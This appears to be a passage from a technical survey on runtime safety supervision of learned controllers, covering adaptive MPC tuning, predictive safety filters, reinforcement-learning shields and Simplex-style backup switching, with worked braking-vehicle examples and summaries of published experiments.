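4. A reinforcement-learning method, Q-learning, adjusts the tuning parameters. It compares the cost that the controller forecast with the cost that followed, and shifts the parameters to reduce the difference. In this way the controller can learn to avoid extreme temperatures or keep further from its constraints. The prediction model remains unchanged.
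5. If T² stops falling but is still above the threshold, engineers fit the prediction model again to new data and reset the tuning parameters to zero.

Mallick and colleagues simulated three changes. In one, the water left the station 1 °C cooler than the controller's setpoint, and in another, demand moved slightly outside the range in the model's training data. Tuning was enough in both cases, and T² was back below the threshold after eight days, though efficiency was slightly lower in the second. In the third, demand changed more, and tuning failed but a new model restored acceptable performance.

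Refitting the model comes last because it needs data from varied operation, and collecting that data may require disturbing the plant or even disconnecting it. Adapting only when necessary also reduces the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a learning system loses what it learned about earlier conditions.

However, T² measures how unusual the operation is, not how harmful it is, so an unusually cheap week could also trigger adaptation. The optimiser is allowed to violate the temperature and flow limits for a penalty, so the scheme can restore performance but does not guarantee safety.

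### How adjustment can go wrong

Adaptation can turn a measurement error into a wrong setting. During the DIII-D experiments by Fu and colleagues, a missing coil calibration corrupted one of the predictor's magnetic signals, and they could not rule out an effect on its output. Suppose faulty data lead the vehicle's supervisor to raise its estimate of braking deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s². It would then wait to intervene until the obstacle was 35 m away instead of 43.3 m, and the vehicle would hit it at 10 m/s. A cautious supervisor can tighten limits on weak evidence but should relax them only after independent confirmation.

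Two adapting layers can also disturb each other. Suppose the vehicle's controller keeps learning on the road and begins to exceed speed limits it has learned are overcautious. If the supervisor responds each time by lowering the limit further, the two can push each other to extremes, although neither is faulty alone. Mallick and colleagues avoid this by running one kind of adaptation at a time. Resetting the tuning parameters also prevents corrections for the old model's errors from distorting the new model.

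Lowering the speed limit preserves the original safety guarantee because it keeps the vehicle further inside the recoverable set that the designers calculated. A new estimate of braking capability can invalidate the guarantee because it changes the set itself. Suppose the vehicle is 50 m from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s when the supervisor detects that the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². The required stopping distance increases from 43.3 to 60 m, and an MPC problem that requires a safe stop no longer has a solution. Even with immediate full braking, the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. Designers therefore need to check in advance every model and setting that the supervisor may adopt, including the transitions between them.

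### When to stop adjusting

The supervisor should stop making adjustments while an override can still work. In the example, it lowers the speed limit at 60 m and might give the learned controller 0.5 s to respond. If the vehicle is still travelling at 20 m/s when it reaches 50 m, only 0.33 s remains before the supervisor must order full braking. The controller has not slowed the vehicle in response to the lower limit, so there is little reason to try another adjustment.

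An override is also needed when the adjustment has reached its limit, as the beam power had on DIII-D, or when the supervisor no longer has a valid estimate of the state. Some dangers develop too fast for adjustment to prevent them. The integrated framework on DIII-D takes milliseconds to respond, so its designers consider it unsuitable for vertical instabilities that can end in a disruption within a millisecond.

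Fu and colleagues tested a stronger response for use during a planned ramp-down. If the predicted disruption risk exceeded 0.4, the control system switched to a faster ramp-down that ended the plasma within 200 ms. All seven discharges that triggered this response either avoided a disruption or disrupted below 0.3 million amperes, which corresponds roughly to a tolerable level on ITER. One discharge that did not trigger it disrupted at 0.36 million amperes. In earlier tests on recorded data, the median warning at this threshold was 250 ms, only 50 ms longer than the faster ramp-down, so many warnings would come too late to complete it.

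## Correcting commands with a predictive safety filter

When a lower target has no effect or comes too late, the supervisor can correct individual commands. The barrier functions described earlier do this by looking one step ahead, but a valid one is hard to find for complex systems. A predictive safety filter instead searches in every cycle for a short sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed command and leaves the system in a safe state. If a valid sequence can start with the proposed command, that command passes unchanged.

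In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) presented the method for reinforcement learning, in which a controller has to try unfamiliar actions to improve. They note that the filter does not depend on where the commands come from, so it could also overrule a student driver. Its task is also easier than the controller's, since keeping a car on the road is generally simpler than driving it well.

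### The optimisation problem

Let x be the measured state, p the proposed command and f the model of the plant. The filter plans N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, and predicts the states x₀ to x_N that would follow. It solves this problem:

minimise |p − u₀|, subject to

- x₀ = x, so the plan starts from the measured state
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), so the plan obeys the model
- every u_i lies within the limits of the actuators
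- every x_i lies in the safe set
- x_N lies in the terminal safe set.

The filter applies only u₀ and solves the problem again in the next cycle. The other commands form a backup plan, which can be as crude as an emergency stop because the system seldom has to carry it out.

The filter has the same constraints as ordinary MPC, but its objective is to change the incoming command as little as possible rather than to perform a task well. The terminal safe set can be small and easy to justify, such as the states in which the system is standing still, because the filter accepts every state from which some plan reaches that set within N steps. These states form a recoverable set, which the designer does not have to compute in advance.

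### A correction worked through

Suppose the braking vehicle is 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 19 m/s. The filter works in steps of 0.5 s, and the learned controller requests an acceleration of 2 m/s². Half a second later, the vehicle would be travelling at 20 m/s, and its distance from the obstacle would be

40 − 19 × 0.5 − ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 30.25 m.

Stopping from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m, so the filter must change the command.

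Let the terminal safe set contain every state with enough room to stop, with full braking as its controller. A plan of one step is then enough. An acceleration u leaves the vehicle 30.5 − 0.125u metres from the obstacle at a speed of 19 + 0.5u, so u must satisfy

(19 + 0.5u)² / 12 ≤ 30.5 − 0.125u.

Multiplying by 12 and collecting the terms gives

0.25u² + 20.5u − 5 ≤ 0,

and the largest u that satisfies this is about 0.24. The filter therefore permits 0.24 m/s² instead of 2. After this step the vehicle is 30.47 m from the obstacle at 19.12 m/s, and 30.47 m is exactly its stopping distance.

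In the next step, only full braking can prevent a collision. Passengers would feel a slight acceleration followed immediately by an emergency stop, because the filter minimized the change to the current command without accounting for how large the next change must be.

The model must also include the 0.5 s reaction delay used earlier. If the vehicle holds 19 m/s during that delay, the filter has to command braking of about 5.7 m/s² instead.

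### Why a valid plan remains available

Suppose the filter has found a plan and applies its first command, u₀. If the model is accurate, the system reaches the predicted state x₁. From there, the commands u₁ to u_{N−1} lead to x_N in the terminal safe set, where the terminal controller can supply one more command that keeps the system in the set. These commands form a new plan of length N that satisfies every constraint. If the problem has a solution now, it therefore has one at the next step, and by the same reasoning at every later step.

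The nominal controller cannot break this chain of valid plans, however bad its proposals are, because a proposal affects only the quantity that the filter minimises and not the constraints. But the filter needs a valid plan to start from, and none exists if it is switched on when the vehicle is 30 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives this argument, which requires an invariant terminal set. Their 2018 version has a weaker requirement. The terminal controller must keep the system within its limits, but the system may leave the terminal set along the way. In some cycles there may then be no full-length plan, even with a perfect model, so the algorithm includes a way to handle this.

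1. Solve the problem for the full horizon N. If there is a solution, apply its first command and store the plan.
2. If there is none, shorten the horizon by one step for each cycle since the last full-length plan, and solve again. The unused part of the stored plan still satisfies the constraints, so a solution exists.
3. If the horizon has shrunk to zero, the system has reached the terminal safe set, and the terminal controller takes over.

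The filter tries again in every cycle to find a plan over the full horizon. With a plan of eight half-second steps, the vehicle could go four seconds without a new full-length plan before it had to rely on the terminal controller.

### Tightening the constraints for model error

Real systems never arrive exactly at x₁. If the plan passes right along a limit, a small prediction error is enough to push the system past it. Designers therefore tighten the constraints, so the plan must satisfy stricter limits than the real system. The margin has to grow along the plan because errors accumulate.

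Suppose the vehicle may end each step up to 0.1 m closer to the obstacle than the model predicts. In the worked example, the errors over the current step and the seven braking steps that follow could add up to 0.8 m, so the filter must reserve that much distance. The permitted command then changes from an acceleration of 0.24 m/s² to slight braking of about 0.2 m/s².

Adding up the worst errors in this way is often too cautious, because the system replans and can partly correct each error before the next one arrives. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 method takes this into account. It multiplies the limits at step i of the plan by 1 − ε_i, where

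ε_i = ε (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ).

Here ε sets the size of the first margin, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a controller can bring the system back to its planned path. The margin soon stops growing if ρ is small, but errors accumulate almost in full if ρ is close to 1. In the pendulum simulation, ρ was 0.99 and ε was 0.02, so the limits shrank by more than a third over a plan of 20 steps.

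They prove that for every choice of ε there is some model error small enough for the filter to tolerate. The theorem does not give the size of that error, and they suggest finding it by simulation. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, measured the error directly for a 23.2-ton construction machine. They started the filter's model from recorded states, gave it the recorded commands followed by a full stop, and compared the predicted positions with the real ones. They used the largest difference as the margin around every obstacle. The procedure is sensible but covers only conditions like those in the recordings.

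*ConDR* (2026) tested a learned reachability filter in a simulated pursuit where the pursuer was faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. The collision rate stayed level until the speed error was roughly as large as the filter's built-in margin, and then rose. However, the overlap between the learned safe region and the true one shrank roughly in proportion to the margin.

### Softening the constraints for recovery

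If a gust or a slippery patch pushes the system further than the margin allows, the optimisation problem may have no solution. The filter then produces no command when the system most needs one. The stored plan may not help either, because it started from a state the system never reached.

The usual remedy is to soften the constraints, which lets the filter exceed a limit by an amount called the slack. In each cycle, the filter first finds the smallest total slack for which a plan exists, then finds the command closest to the proposal given those slacks. When a plan within the original limits exists, the slacks are zero and the filter behaves as before. The actuator limits stay hard because relaxing them would not change what the actuators can physically do.

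Simply softening the limits ensures that the filter always has a solution, but the system could settle just outside those limits, with a small violation in every cycle. To prevent this, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) make the limits slightly stricter at each step of the plan and use a barrier function to measure how far the last predicted state lies outside the terminal set. They prove that the total violation then falls from one step to the next until the original problem has a solution again. They also demonstrate the recovery in simulations, one of which involves a vehicle.

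Softening a constraint is useful only if there is some margin between the limit and actual harm. A vehicle that must stay 5 m from an obstacle can come closer than that and still back away before a collision, which would be irreversible.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows softening in use on a slippery surface. The researchers lowered the friction between a vehicle and the ground without changing the filter's models, then compared a planner with and without the filter on 16 obstacle layouts.

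| Friction, relative to the model | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The filter used slack in 0.16% of steps at normal friction and 1.0 to 1.4% at reduced friction, so the relaxation absorbed part of the model error. With only 16 layouts, even the difference between seven and one could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

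### Filters built on learned dynamics

When accurate equations of motion are unavailable, the filter's model can be learned from data. The optimiser may then choose a plan that satisfies the constraints only because the model is wrong. For example, a model trained on dry roads might wrongly predict that the vehicle can stop within 10 m on ice, and the optimiser would treat driving onto the ice as a valid plan.

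The 2018 filter deals with this by restricting the plan to states and commands for which the model's estimated error is small. In the pendulum test, the learned controller had to swing the pendulum from hanging down to upright, at 180°, without passing 185°. The model began with only a little data from around the hanging position. After eight attempts, the pendulum reached upright without having violated the limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method overshot.

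*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, by Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to neural networks. The method trains several networks on the same data. The filter excludes regions where the networks disagree from its plans, because disagreement means there was too little data there. Where they agree, the remaining spread in their predictions reflects randomness in the plant. The method also draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, meant to contain every state the system could reach. In 100,000 simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the true states stayed inside the predicted ellipsoids.

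The filter then supervised learning on a simulated pendulum, cart and drone, the last with 12 state variables. It allowed fewer violations than an earlier filter that also used several networks but did not exclude uncertain regions, and the improvement was larger for the cart and the drone. Learning performance was about the same as without a filter. However, the tests used a simplified version of the method, to which the formal guarantee does not apply. The ellipsoid test also assumed constants that engineers often do not know. The optimisation converges slowly too, so the method is not yet ready for a real drone.

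### Back-and-forth corrections

Near a limit, a predictive filter and a learned controller can keep undoing each other's commands, which engineers call chattering. Much the same happens with the reachability filters described earlier.

Chattering can damage actuators and transmissions, and it can also undermine the safety argument. As *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) points out, the bounds on model error come from tests that may not have included such rapid command changes. The real error may then exceed the margin.

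This happens because the basic filter's objective compares only the first command with the proposal. A multi-step filter runs the nominal controller on the model to predict its next N commands, then minimises the total difference between those commands and the filter's own. In the worked example, such a filter could spread the braking over several steps instead of permitting a slight acceleration first. The filter needs a copy of the nominal controller that it can run many times per cycle, so the method cannot be used when the commands come from a human driver.

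Roullier and colleagues compared these filters on their loader, a vehicle with a front and a rear body joined in the middle. It has few sensors and does not measure its own gear or hydraulic pressure, so it is hard to model accurately. They therefore trained a low-level controller to follow speed commands. With this controller, the loader behaves much more simply, so the filter's model needs only a few equations. A second learned controller, the nominal one, follows the planned path and sends commands to the filter four times a second. The terminal safe set contains the states from which the loader can stop before reaching an obstacle. By their formula, the stopping distance from a steady 2 m/s is about 3.3 m, plus an allowance for the movement of the two bodies as they turn.

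They also built an enhanced multi-step filter, because similar commands do not guarantee a similar path. After swerving around an obstacle, a machine can repeat the controller's original commands and stay permanently to one side of its route. The enhanced filter compares commands while the machine is close to the nominal plan, and gradually shifts to comparing positions as it moves away. The table gives the results for one simulated course with several obstacles.

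| Measure | Single-step filter | Multi-step filter | Enhanced filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the reference position | 1.65 m (first 27 s) | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Smallest clearance from an obstacle | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Average rate of change of the speed command | 2.04 m/s² | 0.14 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² |
| Time to finish | did not finish | 177 s | 137 s |

With the single-step filter, the loader began to chatter in front of the first obstacle and never got past it, even though all three filters included the same penalty for abrupt commands. The plain multi-step filter gave the smoothest commands and the widest clearance, while the enhanced one was faster and kept closer to the route. The better choice between these two depends on whether the site needs precise route-following or more distance from obstacles.

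Only the enhanced filter ran on the real loader. The researchers placed the reference path 0.75 m from the corridor walls, but the loader is about 3 m wide, so it would have hit them if it had followed the path exactly. The filter kept the side of the loader at least about 0.5 m from the walls and then returned it to the path. This shows that the method works on a heavy machine, but the evidence that it outperforms the other filters comes only from the simulation.

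### Solver deadlines

The feasibility argument shows that a solution exists, but the computer still has to find it in time. Gao and colleagues stress that the guarantees of predictive filters depend on the optimisation finishing in time and do not cover arbitrary solver failures. On the loader, a new command arrived every 0.28 s on average, instead of the planned 0.25 s. The longest gap, 0.59 s, occurred while the loader was moving slowly towards its final position. At 2 m/s, the extra 0.34 s would have carried the machine 0.7 m further, which is more than its clearance from the walls.

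When the solver is late, the supervisor should apply the next command of the stored plan, which in the worked example is full braking. Repeating the last command of 0.24 m/s² for another half-second would leave the vehicle 20.9 m from the obstacle at 19.2 m/s. Even with full braking from there, it would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h). The supervisor also should not apply an unfinished solution without checking it, because a solver's intermediate plans often violate the constraints.

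A filter can also start its computation earlier. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) describes a barrier-function filter that estimates how quickly the safety margin could run out and starts computing while there is enough margin left to finish. In a spacecraft simulation, it kept the spacecraft within its limits while solving 142 optimisation problems instead of 2,401. The safety guarantee requires exact knowledge of the state and a known upper bound on the computation time.

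Such a bound is hard to give for a solver that repeats its calculation until the result is good enough. For small systems, engineers can avoid the solver by computing all the answers beforehand. If the model is linear and the objective quadratic, the possible states and proposed commands can be divided into a finite number of regions, each with a linear formula for the best command. During operation, the computer only finds the current region and evaluates its formula.

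Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), at Bosch, applied a safety filter to an electric motor in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. The motor's controller needs a new command every 150 µs. The filter has 127 regions, and its slowest possible evaluation takes 28.04 µs, which leaves about 122 µs for everything else. It looks one step ahead and uses an invariant set computed in advance, instead of planning over a horizon as a predictive filter does. This calculation is short and fixed, which guarantees the upper bound on its running time.

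Like the barrier functions described earlier, the filter limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. A single setting, s, determines how early it intervenes:

next h ≥ (1 − s) h.

With s = 1, the filter intervenes only at the edge of the set. With s = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, so the corrections come earlier and are gentler. Engineers could adjust s on the running motor.

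The motor model has only two state variables, and the number of regions can grow rapidly with more variables. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the Bosch researchers solved the problem online instead, which took 3.4 ms on average. That is fast enough for many robots but more than twenty times too slow for the motor.

### Learned approximations with a check

A neural network can imitate the solver and always takes about the same time, but its answers may violate the constraints. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, by Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), therefore checks the network's answers instead of trusting them. The network in that paper replaces an MPC controller rather than a filter, but the same check would work for either.

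The network outputs a complete plan, which the computer simulates using the model. The computer accepts the plan only if it satisfies every constraint, ends in the terminal safe set and scores at most slightly worse than the stored plan on the control objective. Otherwise, the computer continues with the stored plan. Checking a plan is much quicker than finding one. If the model is right, a bad network makes the control less efficient but not less safe.

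Clement and colleagues tested this in simulation on a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle and a robot arm. Between 97.2% and 99.1% of the network's plans passed the check. One decision took 0.32 to 0.46 ms, while the conventional solver averaged 12 to 35 ms. On the robot arm, the solver averaged 35 ms with a standard deviation of 270 ms, so a few solves must have taken far longer than the average. The network's plans led to violations in 0.6 to 7% of runs without the check and in none with it.

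These tests used the same model for planning and for the simulated plant, so they contained no model error. The guarantee also does not cover noisy measurements. Approximating the filter with a neural network does not always save much time. In a steering simulation by the Bosch researchers, an exact filter took 5.95 ms per step, while its neural approximation took 5.47 ms and had a weaker guarantee.

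### Car tests with the wrong grip

Critics object that a safety filter is only as good as its model. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) measured how much model error a filter can tolerate. Their filter uses a learned reachability function instead of an online plan, but it depends on its model in the same way. It takes the road's grip as an input, so the researchers could deliberately give it a wrong value.

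In simulation, a badly tuned racing controller left its corridor in every run without the filter and in none with the filter and the correct grip coefficient. Errors of up to about 0.10 in the coefficient were harmless. With a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.20 led to violations in 40% of runs when the assumed grip was too low and 43% when it was too high. An error of 0.30 led to violations in roughly 90% of runs in both directions.

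Surprisingly, assuming too little grip also led to violations. In the braking example, underestimating the brakes only makes the vehicle stop early. In a fast bend, an error in either direction can be unsafe, because the right steering command depends on how the tyres respond. Overestimating grip was still much worse on slippery surfaces. At a true grip of 0.72, an assumed grip of 0.92 led to violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for an assumed grip of 0.52.

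The researchers then put the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry test track and asked a professional driver to try to leave the corridor. The true grip was 0.92, and they set the assumed value to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00. The car stayed inside in every run, with accelerations close to 1 g. This is strong evidence that the filter can resist a determined driver, but weaker evidence that it can tolerate model error, because the largest error on the track was 0.12 and the simulated failures began at 0.20. The filter also constrained only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the boundary without counting as a violation.

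Designers can account for uncertain grip by assuming the worst case within a range of values. In simulations on unfamiliar tracks, allowing for 10% more or less grip lowered the average speed by only about 3%, from 13.07 to 12.66 m/s. This protects against small errors, but a range wide enough to cover both dry asphalt and ice would slow the car far more. A car that may encounter both surfaces therefore needs to estimate the grip as it drives.

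### Are the filters too conservative?

Filters are also criticized for blocking too much, and some do reject commands that would have been safe. On the test track, the filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time while the car was moving, but this is hardly a fair measure of overblocking because the driver was trying to leave the corridor.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies one reason a filter may reject a safe command. Some filters check whether the system could switch to its backup after one more step. Suppose a vehicle whose backup is to stop is approaching a level crossing and can no longer stop before the rails. Braking now would leave it standing on them, so the filter rejects the command to continue and applies the backup, even though two more seconds of driving would take the vehicle safely across. This happens because the switching time is fixed in advance. A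 predictive filter that optimises the whole plan can drive across first and stop afterwards, if its horizon is long enough and its terminal safe set includes the far side.

Some of the lost performance arises because a controller trained without a filter keeps issuing commands that the filter then changes. In *FAITH* (2026), removing the filter's corrections from training lowered the controller's performance and slightly reduced safety. Developers can therefore recover part of the lost performance by training the controller with the filter in place, though they must retrain it if the filter changes much.

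A filter can even improve performance. On the slippery obstacle layouts, the filtered vehicle reached its goal more often because it crashed less. However, the filter must keep a margin for model error, which limits where the vehicle can go. A loader with a margin of 1 m cannot use a gap that leaves only 0.5 m on each side, however good its optimiser is. Engineers can safely reduce that margin only by improving the model or the measurements.

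## Blocking actions and handing control to a backup controller

A safety filter can reduce an acceleration from 2 to 0.24 m/s², but many actions have no milder version. A vehicle either changes lanes or stays in its lane, and a computer either restarts a program or leaves it running. For such actions, the supervisor needs a rule for which ones to forbid in each situation. If forbidding actions cannot keep the system safe, the supervisor has to hand control to the backup controller.

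### Calculating which actions to forbid

The discrete theory of Ramadge and Wonham gives a way to calculate such a rule when the supervisor can disable some events but not others. Suppose the vehicle's backup controller must sometimes restart to load an update. During a restart, nothing can replace the learned controller if it fails. In the table, "Driving" means the backup is ready, and "Restarting" means the vehicle is on the road while the backup restarts.

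| State | Events the supervisor can disable | Events it cannot disable |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | set off → Driving; restart the backup → Parked | none |
| Driving | park → Parked; restart the backup → Restarting | learned controller fails → Parked, because the backup stops the vehicle |
| Restarting | none | restart finishes → Driving; learned controller fails → Uncontrolled |
| Uncontrolled | none | vehicle hits something → Collision |
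| Collision | none | none |

The calculation works backwards from the state to avoid.

1. Start a list of forbidden states with Collision.
2. Add every state from which an event that the supervisor cannot disable leads into the list. This adds Uncontrolled.
3. Repeat until the list stops growing. The next round adds Restarting, because the learned controller may fail during the restart. Driving stays off the list, because the only event that leads from it into the list is the restart command, which the supervisor can disable.
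4. In the remaining states, disable the events that lead into the list. There is only one, restarting the backup while driving.

The vehicle may still restart its backup when parked. A supervisor that never allowed a restart would also prevent the collision, but the backup would never receive an update. The calculated supervisor is the least restrictive safe one, because allowing any event it blocks would make a collision possible.

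The full method also removes states from which no permitted sequence of events leads to a chosen end state, such as Parked. Removing a state can create new dead ends or new dangers, so the algorithm repeats both steps until nothing changes. The main practical obstacle is the number of states, since ten components with five states each have almost ten million combinations.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

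Reinforcement learning researchers use the same idea and call it a "shield". *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that designers supply a formal safety requirement and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the environment and finds every action that leaves the agent able to avoid violations forever. The environment's moves correspond to the events that a discrete supervisor cannot disable.

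A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In the example, the agent would not have the option to "restart the backup" while the vehicle is driving. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both can operate during training. Without a shield, an agent that learns by trial and error would have to cause many violations to learn that they are bad. Penalising violations in the reward also makes the trained agent safer, but it does not prevent violations during training.

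A worst-case calculation rules out restarting on the road even if the learned controller almost never fails. If the controller fails once in 1,000 hours and a restart takes 36 seconds, the chance of a failure during a restart is 1 in 100,000. A probabilistic shield calculates such probabilities and blocks an action only if the chance of staying safe is below a threshold. With a threshold of 99.99%, it would permit the restart. Over 100 restarts, however, the risk accumulates to about 1 in 1,000.

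Könighofer and colleagues cite a test by Giacobbe and others of 43 safety properties across 31 Atari games. Shields that checked a limited number of steps ahead produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time. Video games are a favourable case, though, because their rules are fixed and a computer can simulate future steps exactly.

In larger environments, a table of safe actions for every state takes too long to compute and too much memory to store. A shield can instead analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running. This analysis is not guaranteed to finish within a set time, so it suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a vehicle moving at 20 m/s. With continuous states and actions, no algorithm can find the least restrictive shield in every case, so designers have to accept one that forbids more actions than necessary.

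### Blocking the actions of software agents

Blocking can also keep software agents from working against each other. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two agents on a working 5G software system with simulated radio signals. One agent gave more capacity to a group of users who needed short delays, and the other saved energy by lowering the total capacity. Neither had information about the other. An arbiter checked each proposed change and rejected it if the combined quotas would exceed the total capacity, if the same setting had changed too recently, or if the change was too small to matter.

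The arbiter reduced the share of measurement periods in which a second group of users received too little data from 40% to 0.3%. But the delay-reducing agent had caused shortfalls in 55% of periods when it ran alone, so conflict between the agents cannot fully explain them. The arbiter also didn't help the users it was supposed to favour. Their delays exceeded the target in 93% of periods, compared with 85% without the arbiter and 83% with fixed quotas and no agents.

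The arbiter checks only the declared effect of an action, so in principle it could supervise agents built on language models, though the two agents in the test followed simple fixed rules. An agent that misjudged the effects of its actions would also need a check on the actual effects afterwards, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest as an extension.

### The Simplex rule

Under the Simplex rule, the supervisor lets a command through only if the state one cycle later is still recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Checking only the present state would not be enough. If the learned controller holds the vehicle at 20 m/s, the vehicle covers 2 m per cycle and needs 33.3 m to stop, ignoring reaction delay, so it may have enough room to stop now but not one cycle later.

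| Distance now | Distance after one more cycle | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36 m | 34 m | let the command through |
| 34 m | 32 m | switch to the backup |

Full braking that starts 34 m from the obstacle stops the vehicle with 0.7 m to spare. A supervisor that checked only the current distance would accept 34 m and let the vehicle continue to 32 m. Even with full braking from there, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s.

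The original Simplex design requires engineers to prove in advance that the backup controller works and to identify the states from which it works. If the plant's equations and limits are linear, they can obtain both the proof and the states by solving a standard set of matrix inequalities. Mehmood and colleagues note that no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear plants, which has kept Simplex from wider use.

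### Checking the backup plan during operation

The Black-Box Simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues doesn't need a backup controller that has been proven safe. The supervisor always stores one plan that it has already checked.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then leads to safety.
3. The supervisor simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the system stays within its limits throughout and can remain safe forever afterwards.
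4. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. After a rejection, the stored plan remains.
5. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the supervisor deletes that command from the plan.

At 36 m, the vehicle's supervisor accepts the plan "hold speed for one cycle, then brake fully". At 34 m, it rejects the same proposal, but the vehicle still has the rest of the earlier plan, which is the full braking it needs. That plan would still be available if the backup controller crashed at that moment or proposed something absurd.

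The safety proof uses the same reasoning as the proof for predictive safety filters, in which the rest of a safe plan stays available until another safe plan replaces it. The proof assumes that a safe plan is available at the start, that the check is correct, and that the model covers every disturbance. A second theorem states that the learned controller keeps full control if every command it proposes is recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the supervisor accepts every such plan.

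Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s flying across a circle towards one another. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup controller consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft, and nobody had proved it safe for larger groups.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks used directly | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
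|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on much longer detours than necessary. The checked version intervened only enough to keep the aircraft separated.

Computing time may limit the method. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A computer that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second decision cycle, so longer plans would require parallel computing. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because the stored plan continues, but the learned controller cannot act until a check finishes in time. The aircraft tests also assumed an exact model. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, allowing for sensor errors or disturbances took only about 2 ms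 per check, but the range of possible positions widened along the plan, which makes long plans harder to accept.

### Learning from an intervention and cooperating before one

In the original Simplex design, the backup usually keeps control once it has taken over, and nothing corrects the learned controller's mistake. Neural Simplex retrains the learned controller during operation after an unsafe command, then later returns control to it. The switching rule remains active, so safety does not depend on successful retraining. Engineers must still verify the backup in advance.

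In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the intervention. When the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the supervisor sends it the violated limits, such as the position of an obstacle it missed, and requests a new proposal. If this also fails the check, the backup takes over. Every action that reaches the plant has either passed the check or comes from the backup, so the second attempt does not weaken the guarantee. However, the proof does not account for the time the second attempt takes. If the vehicle's controller needed 0.2 s to plan again, the supervisor would have to act 4 m earlier.

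The design's more controversial feature lets the safety layer use some outputs of the learned system, which safety standards normally prohibit. The safety layer has its own laser-based obstacle detector with provable limits, but without lane information it may brake for a car parked harmlessly beside the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore let it use the learned lane detector, provided that lane detection and learned obstacle detection do not depend on each other. They prohibit it from using any component that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both that detector and its safeguard.

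They tested this in a driving simulator with ten runs per case, in which the learned system always missed the obstacle.

| Safeguard | Collisions, obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safety layer without lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A separate test of the request for a new proposal used another simulator and a planner that could accept limits on its proposals. The vehicle completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake.

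The benefit is clear, but the independence condition only rules out one detector feeding the other, so a common cause could still make both fail. In the test, both outputs came from the same end-to-end network and the same camera and laser data, so glare or heavy rain might corrupt both. The risk calculation by Bansal and colleagues shows how such joint failures raise the accident risk. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident with probability 0.2 and an unprotected obstacle fault with probability 0.5, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half of the time. The accident probability is then 0.6 without a safeguard, 0.2 with a separate safety layer and 0.4 with one that uses the learned lanes. The guarantee also covers only stationary obstacles and working sensors.

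The four designs differ mainly in what engineers must establish beforehand.

| Design | Needed in advance | When a proposal fails the check | Return of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | proven backup and its recoverable set | backup takes over | often none |
| Black-Box Simplex | correct check and one safe plan | stored plan continues | when a new plan passes |
| Neural Simplex | proven backup and its recoverable set | backup takes over and the network retrains | after the danger has passed |
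| Synergistic Simplex | proven safety layer and independent learned inputs | learned controller tries again, then backup | when a proposal passes |

### Returning control without rapid switching

The system loses performance if the backup keeps control longer than necessary, but the same danger may return at once if the backup gives up control too early. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. That condition can be a fixed time, a particular state or a human operator's approval.

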